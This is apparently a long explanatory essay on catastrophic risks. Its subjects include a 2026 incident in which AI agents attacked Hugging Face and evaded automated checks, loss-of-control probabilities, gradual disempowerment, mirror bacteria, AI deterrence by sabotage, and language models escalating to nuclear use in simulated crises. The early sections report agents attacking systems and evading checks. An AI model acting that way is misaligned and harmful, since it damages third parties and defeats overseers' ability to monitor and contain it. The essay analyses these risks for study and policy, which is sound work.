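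The records also give reasons to think the step is large. Wijk and colleagues found many attempts to evade automated checks, but only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to avoid detection by people. Most attempts at evasion dealt only with the next obstacle. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, some agents assumed a service was temporarily down and decided to wait. Systems that intended to take over would presumably have recognised that someone was fighting back.

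Christiano has given several probabilities, which describe different things:

| When, in 2026 | What might happen | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | None reported | 4% |
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | None reported | 15% |
| November | AI takeover | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |
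| November | AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within one year | Nothing slows development | About 1 in 3 |

The September figures appear in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which takes them from the technology site Gizmodo. The last estimate comes from the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) and concerns what AI could do, not what it would try to do. The even odds apply to a reckless path that Christiano does not expect the world to follow. He hopes the real probability is much lower, but thinks the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even with realistic government action.

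He also says that there is no model or set of comparable past cases from which to calculate such a number, so every figure is a personal judgement. He became more pessimistic during the autumn, partly because, by his account, AI had made more progress in mathematics in October than in the previous decade. In September he had thought a sustained acceleration of AI progress was about 50% likely. In November he put the chance at about two thirds, with low confidence.

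### Reasons for caution

One hacked company is weak evidence that humans will lose control of the world. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano himself says that the attack and similar incidents did "very small-scale harms", but that much more powerful systems behaving the same way might cause irreversible harm. Hugging Face removed the agents and replaced its credentials, and OpenAI's customers lost no data. Nobody can be certain of getting copied data back, but both companies could repair the rest of the damage.

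The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The impossible tasks were especially important, since the 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers' models use, the tendency to attack computer systems fell more than 100-fold in some experiments. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps.

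These results are preliminary and come from a company defending its own products, but they suggest that ordinary safeguards help a great deal. Growth in the number of agents could cancel that benefit. If each agent became 100 times less likely to cause an incident but there were 100 times as many agents, there would be as many incidents as before. If the number of agents grew 25-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse project for AI research effort, it would rise 100-fold in about 17 months.

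OpenAI describes the July test, which it ran with reduced safeguards, as routine, and developers have to run such tests on their most capable models before anyone else can use them. The agents with the fewest safeguards may therefore often be the most capable ones. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved, and its customers use it with safeguards that OpenAI had switched off.

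Good defences were only part of the reason the attack was contained. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them but do not know which one, and OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face expelled the remaining agents. If the coordinators had kept running, the attack might have lasted longer or spread further, or it might have faded anyway because the agents had found nothing useful about the scorer.

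Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and said it might be the last one. The evidence that it was a major warning shot is strong, but the suggestion that it might be the last assumes that more capable agents would either hide their misbehaviour or do irreversible harm the first time they were caught, which the July attack cannot show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's more modest worry that companies' risk assessment methods are probably not mature enough for them to notice "when things are starting to go off the rails". OpenAI's conduct between May and July is good evidence for this.

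### Losing control one reasonable step at a time

Humans could also lose control without any attack. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might hand so many functions to AI that they could no longer influence society's direction, even if no AI system tried to seize power. Co-author David Duvenaud discussed the idea in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*.

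They start with why institutions serve people today. Laws and elections are part of the reason, but institutions also need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This gives ordinary people some power even where their formal rights are weak, because they can strike, emigrate, refuse orders or stop buying. If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions could do without human cooperation, and people would lose that power.

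Each step could be sensible. A bank lets AI assess loans because it makes fewer mistakes, and a ministry lets AI draft regulations because it can finish them in a day. An organisation that refuses falls behind its competitors. After some years, the human experts have retired and nobody has trained replacements. The bank and the ministry still have the legal right to take the decisions back, but they lack the people to make them. Changes in one part of society would also weaken protection in another. A government that collected its revenue from automated companies would depend less on its citizens, and those companies could use their wealth to influence the law and public opinion.

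Three researchers investigating the July attack could not read thousands of pages of agents' reasoning in six days, so they used an AI model to read them and had to trust much of its output. This was reasonable, since they would otherwise have known far less. Christiano expects people to depend on AI in this way for much of AI development, because humans will find the work extremely hard to follow.

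An important objection is that obedient AI would help people avoid this outcome. If AI systems did what their users wanted, citizens could ask whether they were losing influence and how to keep it. Owners could instruct their companies' systems to protect human interests, and voters could demand taxes, public ownership or limits on automation. On this view, people would permanently lose control only if AI disobeyed them, which is again the problem of takeover.

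The objection works better for individuals than for societies. A company's AI might honestly advise it to automate further because its rivals are doing so, even if everyone would prefer a slower pace. Good advice alone would not solve this commitment problem, since no company could count on its rivals to slow down too. But societies have sometimes solved such problems, for example with laws against child labour, and AI might make agreements easier to negotiate and monitor. No society has yet handed over enough to AI to test either side of the argument.

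The slow route would leave far more time to respond than Hugging Face had during the attack. For years, any step that proved to be a mistake could be reversed. But there would be no warning when the steps became irreversible, and by then the officials who had to judge whether that had happened might be relying on AI to tell them.

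## Mirror bacteria and weapons that arrive faster than defences

Qureshi's argument also depends on dangerous technologies arriving before anyone understands them or has built defences against them. Mirror bacteria are an unusual test of this because scientists identified the danger before anyone could cause it. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. Nobody has made one, but in 2019 a group of American biologists thought somebody should try. By 2024, many of them were campaigning to prevent anyone from ever making one.

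### Why an immune system might not recognise them

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms that, like left and right gloves, don't match however you turn them. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror organism would reverse both. It could only come from a laboratory, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of existing life's molecules at once.

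Molecules in the body recognise one another largely by shape. People can taste left-handed glucose, for example, but cannot digest it because their enzymes don't fit it. The immune system may have the same difficulty with mirror bacteria. The first immune cells to respond to an infection have receptors that attach to molecules on the invader, and most of these receptors and molecules are handed. If they don't fit together, the body may not detect the infection. Later defences might fail too. Before making antibodies, the body usually cuts an invader's proteins into pieces and presents them to other immune cells, but mirror proteins resisted this cutting in experiments.

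Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried about mirror bacteria at first, because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. Ornes (2026) reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that Hand changed his mind when he looked at the immune steps that come before antibody production.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could lead to a catastrophe. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system removes them. Mirror bacteria might multiply instead, possibly in many species, since they would not need special adaptations to each one. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to eat them. They would have less food, because many nutrients would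 have the wrong handedness for them, but some nutrients have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues "cannot rule out" that such bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

Recovery would then be very unlikely. Laboratories, harvests and governments survived COVID-19, but mirror bacteria could infect crops and people at the same time, and nobody could remove them from the world's soil and water.

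### From a research goal to a warning

Chemists at Purdue University raised the problem in 1992, soon after a team made the first mirror-image protein. They wrote that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life", according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Few people followed this up, because making such an organism seemed far beyond anyone's ability.

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation. They chose mirror bacteria, which might teach them about the origin of life and produce long-lasting drugs. The foundation made two awards that year totalling nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), for work that aimed to "design, construct, and safely deploy" mirror cells. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who was at the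 meeting, told Ornes that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended. The chemists and cell biologists also did not know how much progress the other field had made.

The correction began in 2019, when Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about catastrophic biological risks, started funding Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biosecurity, including mirror life. In February 2022, Esvelt explained his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman found no mistake, and neither did the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. From late 2023, a larger group tried to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. One member was Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared in the 2019 funding. Glass joined the discussions in early 2024 and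 realised that two decades of his work might be leading towards a catastrophe.

Thirty-eight scientists published the warning in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. Most of them had initially doubted that the risk was serious, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They estimated that the ability to create mirror bacteria was "likely at least a decade away" and would require large investments. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safety features, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. They argued that safety features would not be enough, because laboratories have accidents and other people could later make a version without those features.

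### What governments and funders did next

In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar in California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life. Scientists writing in Think Global Health say they know of nobody who still has creating mirror life as a long-term goal. Further meetings followed in Paris, Manchester and other cities, and major funders such as the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation announced they would not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe.

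International bodies took up the issue in 2026. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, published in February, describes the years remaining as a window for preventing the risk. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. A UNESCO bioethics committee has gone further and recommended a worldwide moratorium.

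The firmest step came from the U.S. Government, whose *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) prohibits federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous. A footnote extends the prohibition to creating mirror organisms, and another states that stopping all such work, including privately funded work, would need a new law. The policy also allows researchers to design new biological agents on a computer, unless the project involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. There is still no binding worldwide ban, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes.

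### Scientists who disagree

Some critics think mirror life is too remote to justify restrictions now. Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, argues this in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025). His group needed nearly four years to make a single mirror-image protein fragment, and a cell has hundreds to thousands of different components. Nobody yet knows how to assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Zhu compares early restrictions to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity.

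Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that most experts expect mirror bacteria to be one to three decades away. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) records that participants in a British expert meeting thought they would take "at least decades".

A more fundamental criticism is that mirror bacteria might not be very dangerous. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage". The British experts noted that the wrong handedness might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but also make it worse at causing disease, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger. Some bacterial sugars already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and the immune system can recognise both. At an American workshop in September 2025, scientists still disagreed about whether mirror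 organisms could survive in nature, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

Zhu also worries that a ban could cover too much. Mirror molecules last longer in the body and provoke milder immune reactions, so dozens are in development as drugs for cancer, infections and other diseases. Adamala and colleagues also want this work to continue, but Adamala would stop short of building mirror ribosomes, which are mirror versions of the structures that make proteins in a cell. Zhu wants to build one because it could produce drug candidates much faster.

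Mirror life is a long way off, but that is a weak reason to delay promising not to create it, because the promise gives up very little. Adamala and colleagues argue that other methods could supply the useful molecules. Ellington may well be right that such bacteria would die out, but only creating one could fully settle the question. Someone who thought the worst outcome had just a 1% chance could still reasonably refuse to run that test. The critics have a better case against banning earlier stages of research, which would harm patients and might stop experiments that would clarify the danger. Zhu, whose laboratory works on these molecules, declares competing interests, but the British experts, who took a much broader view, also warned against restricting components too tightly.

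### The same warning at ten times the speed

Giving up the goal was a good decision, given what people knew in 2024. The scientists consulted the specialists who had been missing in 2019 and looked for evidence against their own conclusion. They also chose the option they could reverse, since someone can still create mirror bacteria if later research shows that they are harmless.

They were also lucky. The 1992 warning changed almost nothing for 27 years, and the 2019 meeting moved money in the wrong direction. The correction depended on one funder's interest and a few people's persistence, and it came in time because the underlying science advanced slowly.

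A simple calculation shows how much that slowness mattered. Let *L* be the time between the first serious suspicion and the point when someone could cause the harm. Let *R* be the time people need to respond, and *k* the factor by which technology speeds up while people do not. Then:

**time to spare = *L* / *k* − *R***

Suppose the serious suspicion began at Esvelt's dinner with Relman in February 2022, and that someone could make a mirror bacterium in December 2034, ten years after the warning. *L* is then 12 years and 10 months. *R* is 4 years and 5 months, the time from the dinner to the American funding ban.

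| Speed of technology | From the dinner to the first possible mirror bacterium | The funding ban comes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 years 10 months | 8 years 5 months early |
| 3 times | 4 years 3 months | 2 months late |
| 10 times | 1 year 3 months | 3 years 2 months late |

If progress had been ten times faster, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse project, someone could have made a mirror bacterium in the spring of 2023, before the larger group had started trying to disprove the hypothesis. With the same speedup, the ban would still come about a year late even if the real wait for a mirror bacterium after the 2024 warning is 30 years instead of ten.

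The calculation is only an illustration, and it probably exaggerates the problem, because ten years was the scientists' minimum and much of the work is slow laboratory chemistry, which AI would speed up less than work on a computer. AI might also have shortened the response. The mistake in 2019 happened partly because specialists did not know one another's fields, and an AI system familiar with both immunology and synthetic biology might have raised the concern before the meeting ended. It would have helped less during the 19 months between the published warning and the American ban, when people had to persuade officials and write rules.

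Zhu, one of the critics, proposes waiting to regulate mirror life until scientists have assembled an ordinary self-replicating cell from separate parts. He expects there to be enough time after that. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. According to the Straits Times article, it is neither mirror life nor truly alive, so it falls short of Zhu's checkpoint. But his plan is safe only if the steps from that checkpoint to mirror life stay slow, and a general acceleration of research would shorten them too.

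### How far AI has shortened the interval so far

Most forecasts about mirror life leave out AI. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post about the 2024 warning, puts the creation of mirror life decades away but explicitly excludes any speed-up from AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that a sufficiently powerful AI model, more capable than any that existed then, could make it possible considerably sooner. This is a forecast from someone whose company builds AI models, and no public evidence shows that AI has already brought mirror bacteria much closer.

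There is more evidence about existing biological dangers, where AI might help unskilled people do what experts can already do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the best experiment, a randomised trial with 153 novices. They worked in a laboratory on tasks that resembled parts of a virologist's work. Some could use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and the rest had only the internet. Of those with LLMs, 5.2% completed the central tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

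This result is only limited reassurance, because just four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. By a standard approximation, those numbers are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be to AI nearly tripling it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers combined the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, which includes the possibility that AI didn't help. The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 turned most novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect, which would still matter if very many people had access.

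The models have improved since then, and developers now express more concern about them. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI introduced stronger safeguards for some models because they could not rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

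Anthropic's statement and the trial can both be right, because skilled teams may gain much more from AI than novices do. Skilled teams can recognise a wrong answer and already know how to handle equipment. But the statement is a company's assessment of its own product, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with the models of 2026. AI has probably made some dangerous biological work easier, but nobody has measured well how much easier.

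### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Mirror bacteria may be one example of a more general danger. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies that do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People have drawn many white and grey balls and no black one so far, but they cannot put a ball back.

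Bostrom thinks luck explains much of this record. Nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to produce, so only states have built them. Physicists did not know this when they began studying nuclear reactions. If anyone could have made a bomb at home from common materials, cities might not have survived.

His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Survivors might recover from either, so devastation in his sense is not always an existential catastrophe. The danger arises under what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three parts:

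- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes
- no authority can reliably solve serious problems that require all states to cooperate
- people have a wide range of motives, and a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

The last condition makes the number of people who can make a weapon very important. Suppose one person in a million would use a certain weapon if they could. If a thousand people can make it, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 0.1%. If a million people can, the chance is about 63%. BBC Science Focus quotes the UN board's concern that progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create and so increase "the range of actors who might attempt" it.

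Bostrom also considers inventions whose hidden dangers cause devastation by accident. Mirror bacteria could have become such a case in 2019, when their supporters wanted to advance medicine and had not seen the risk. The urn metaphor poorly describes what happened next, because scientists examined the dangers before anyone had created the bacteria. Bostrom's argument allows for this, and one of his remedies is to hold back dangerous technologies. Others include much stronger global government and constant surveillance, which he recognises could make tyranny easier.

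### Why defences can lag behind

A serious objection to Bostrom is that new technology also produces defences. The same advances that help an attacker design a pathogen can help a defender design a vaccine, and defenders usually have more money, more scientists and the support of the law. If defences improve at least as fast as weapons, continued invention need not end in devastation.

Bostrom's argument can still hold despite this objection, because it requires only one weapon that defences fail to stop. Biology gives some reasons to expect such a weapon. AI speeds up design more than any other part of developing a defence, but design is often already the quickest part. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but the American regulator did not authorise the vaccine until December. An AI that designed it instantly would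 have saved only those few days, because companies would still have had to test the vaccine on people, manufacture it and deliver it. An attacker does not need to prove that a pathogen is safe or persuade anyone to take it.

According to the Government Office for Science, current systems for detecting health threats would also miss mirror organisms, because they recognise only natural handedness. Once doctors had identified an infection, they could try the few existing antibiotics that work regardless of handedness. The British experts were fairly hopeful about these, but according to the Straits Times article, antibiotics work much less well without help from the immune system. Treating patients would not protect farms and forests, and WHO considers it probably impossible to develop and deploy treatments for every species at risk.

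Some defences avoid these problems. Masks and air filters catch particles whatever their handedness, and governments can stockpile them before they know what the threat is. They would help people indoors but could not protect crops or wild animals.

Prevention can work earlier, when there are far fewer places to protect. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, see mirror life as a rare chance to stop a global threat before it emerges. Funders can refuse grants, suppliers can check orders for synthetic DNA, and AI companies can block dangerous requests. AI could help suppliers and AI companies by recognising suspicious patterns that a human reviewer would miss.

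Such controls depend on the work being difficult. In 2026, a project to create mirror bacteria would take well-funded specialists years, so the main funders could stop it by refusing to pay for it. If AI made the same project cheap enough for a small private group, the American funding ban would not apply, and protection would depend on suppliers and AI companies, most of which have no legal duty to check for such projects.

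## The proposal to deter rival superintelligence projects by sabotage

A funding ban may stop a private group, but it will not stop a powerful government that wants a technology for itself. Qureshi expects advanced AI to bring states into conflict over who controls it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a way to keep that conflict from becoming a war. Governments would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have led to the destruction of both.

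### How the threat would work

If only one country had superintelligence, it might quickly invent weapons that no rival could resist. It might even find a defence against nuclear missiles, which would remove the main reason powerful states do not attack one another. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the plan, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no promise of peaceful use would reassure the other states. They add that those states would also be in danger if the developers lost control of their system. A government that believed these claims would have strong reasons to stop the project while it still could.

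It would probably also have the means. The most advanced AI depends on data centres that cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI laboratories is weak, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible attacks in an escalation ladder, from mildest to most severe. Spies might begin by secretly corrupting a training run. The rival could back down at any point, but if it continued the project, the spies' government could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

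Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM rivals would sabotage a project before anyone could use it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that the victim would not need to know who was responsible, because the expectation of sabotage might be enough to discourage the project.

They think the threats would be much more stable if governments also did the following:

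- told one another which AI work would provoke sabotage, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research for the next generation of AI
- made clear how they would escalate
- avoided protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals saw it as a hostile act
- eventually let rivals verify what they were doing, for instance by checking the location of chips and inspecting data centres.

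The advice about protection conflicts with ordinary security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of open research questions, notes that security would have to be strong enough to keep AI models away from private groups, but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage the projects. A company that cannot keep out foreign spies may also be unable to keep out a well-funded criminal gang.

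Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* distinguishes the forecast that states will sabotage rival artificial superintelligence (ASI) projects from the recommendation that they make this form of deterrence stronger and safer. Hendrycks and Khoja answer several objections by saying that the race to superintelligence would cause the same dangers without their plan. That is a good answer if states would attack anyway. If they would not, teaching them to see a rival's data centres as legitimate targets would create a new danger.

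### Why a coming shift in power can cause a war

War is expensive, so two governments that agreed on its likely result would both be better off dividing what they disputed in line with that result, without fighting. Fearon's 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains why rational governments sometimes fail to do this. They may have secrets about their strength and reasons to bluff, or they may face a commitment problem, in which neither can trust the other to keep a deal.

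Suppose that states A and B both want a prize worth 100, and that each would lose 15 by fighting a war. A would win a war today with probability 0.7, but B is growing stronger, so A's probability of winning would later fall to 0.3. Fighting today is worth 0.7 × 100 − 15 = 55 to A.

| | Today | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning a war | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| What war is worth to A | 55 | 15 |
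| What war is worth to B | 15 | 55 |
| Shares for A that both prefer to war | between 55 and 85 | between 15 and 45 |

Today, any split that gives A between 55 and 85 is better for both than war, so they might agree on 70 for A and 30 for B. After the shift, B can demand a new split that gives A only 15, because A could get no more by fighting. If A expects 15 from peace and 55 from an immediate war, it may attack, even though the war would destroy 30 that the two could have shared.

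B would promise to keep to the original split, since a war today is worth only 15 to it. But once B is stronger, it would rather fight than leave A with more than 45, which is less than the 55 A can get by fighting now. So A has no reason to believe the promise unless something binds B to it.

The example assumes that A gains little from peace before the shift. If the time before the shift accounts for a share *w* of the prize's total value, B could let A have everything until then and the minimum afterwards:

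**the most A can count on from peace = 100 × *w* + 15 × (1 − *w*)**

This exceeds 55 only if *w* is above about 47%, and Fearon's general formula gives the same threshold for these numbers. The calculation assumes that the losses from a later war shrink in proportion to what is left of the prize. If power shifts over decades, the rising state has time to compensate the other, but if superintelligence arrived within a year or two, almost all of the prize's value would come after the shift.

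Neither government in the example has made an error of judgement. They agree on the odds, understand each other's motives, and would both like to avoid the war. Better intelligence would only make A more certain that its position would soon worsen. Fearon points out that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not fear an attack. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Powell (2006) later argued that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, lies behind the other commitment problems Fearon described.

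The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and concludes that there is a significant risk of war. Even a state that was behind in both AI and military strength could prefer to fight early. If A's chance of winning were about to fall from 40% to 5%, fighting at once would be worth 25 to A, while B would later concede at most 20.

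Sabotage would give A another choice. Suppose the states now split the prize 70 to 30, and sabotage costs A 5. If it works, the shift never happens and A keeps its 70. If it fails, A ends up with 15. Sabotage is then better than war for A only if it has at least an 82% chance of working. The cost is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that A has one attempt and that B does not strike back. MAIM could prevent a war this way only if governments believed sabotage was reliable.

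### Whether sabotage could come in time

Critics doubt that a government would know when to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours halting the most advanced AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the plan's biggest weakness is its lack of a clear red line. A model that a company trains to write better software will usually also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended it. AI systems will probably take over that research gradually, so a country could approach a full recursion in steps each too small to justify an attack.

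The evidence from Anthropic supports this criticism. METR's researchers had access to the company's internal data and employees, but could still only estimate the company's speed-up within a wide range. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement from stolen documents and intercepted messages, and then decide whether to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. This is a fair point about deliberate attacks on a power grid, which everyone would notice, but it is less convincing for a change inside a laboratory that its own staff may struggle to measure.

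Inspections would make the change easier to see, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could demand them under threat of sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect spying to be enough at first, because AI laboratories protect their secrets poorly, and think formal inspections could follow.

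Even a government that saw the danger might have too little time to stop it. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the critic David Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. They reply that in most projections it takes months or years. The difference matters because a government has to attack, wait for a response and decide whether to go further at each step of the escalation ladder. If the ladder had four steps and each took a month, a government could finish it during a recursion that lasted a year, but not during one that lasted six weeks. Delaney adds that sabotage might be unnecessary if the recursion were very slow, because rivals could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive lead.

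It is also unclear how much damage sabotage would do. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can return to an earlier version if someone corrupts the latest one. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI's critique also describes tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects but never halted development. These few exercises are weak evidence, but they suggest that sabotage may only delay the shift in power.

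A delay could still be useful if governments used it to reach an agreement. But Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a government would lose about as much by stopping its own project as by having it sabotaged. It might therefore carry on and hope that the sabotage failed. To deter it, its rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, which would bring them closer to war.

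Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would help even against a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research. But the protection could itself be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence over an all-out race but warns that AI projects may become very resistant to spies and hackers. If only missile strikes could still stop them, states would no longer have milder forms of sabotage to try first.

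### When warnings look like bluffs

Fearon's other explanation for war, secrets and bluffing, also applies to MAIM. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere but had little effect because German leaders knew that Russia would say the same thing if it were bluffing. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering" from Russia.

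A Chinese or American warning about a data centre could meet the same response. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. He suggests starting with small acts of sabotage to show that the threat is serious. But Fearon explains that a signal is convincing only if a bluffing government would be unwilling to send it, which often means that the signal itself must carry some risk of war.

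The victim could also mistake limited sabotage for the start of a larger attack. Data centres serve banks, hospitals and armed forces as well as AI developers, so an attack on one might look like preparation for an invasion. That mistake would be especially dangerous if striking first gave a large military advantage. In the earlier example, no peaceful split would be safe if striking first instead of second raised a state's chance of winning by more than 30 percentage points. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often so large, but a smaller one would still leave fewer agreements that both sides could trust.

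Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work in a case where the United States leads and China tries to stop it. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he puts the chance that China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States then backs down at another 60%:

**0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%**

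These are one analyst's guesses, and an error in any of them changes the result. But they show that someone can consider each step of the argument more likely than not and still expect the argument as a whole to fail.

Some critics would rather reduce the fear that makes states want to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. If a country could withstand whatever a rival's AI made possible, its chance of winning would fall less, and it would have less reason to fight early. But nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, so nobody can be sure that a defence would survive it. MIRI prefers a much earlier red line, such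 as limits on advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. These would be easier to observe, but countries would have to give up some of the benefits of AI for longer.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

No government has faced a rival on the verge of superintelligence, so researchers cannot study real decisions made in that situation. Some have instead had language models play national leaders in simulated crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues did this with simple conflict scenarios and found that several models tended to escalate. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

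Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then simultaneously chose actions, which did not have to match the announcements. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced an action with a more severe one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

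At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. There were only three all-out nuclear attacks, and in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action that a random accident turned into a full attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. When one side made a nuclear threat or went further, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

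Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. Against the other models, it lost all its open-ended games and won three quarters of those with a deadline. This fits the idea that people decide worse under time pressure, but it fits at least as well with the fact that a losing player with a deadline is in a similar position to state A, which will lose what it has if it waits. Payne also warns that the games with deadlines had different storylines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the story.

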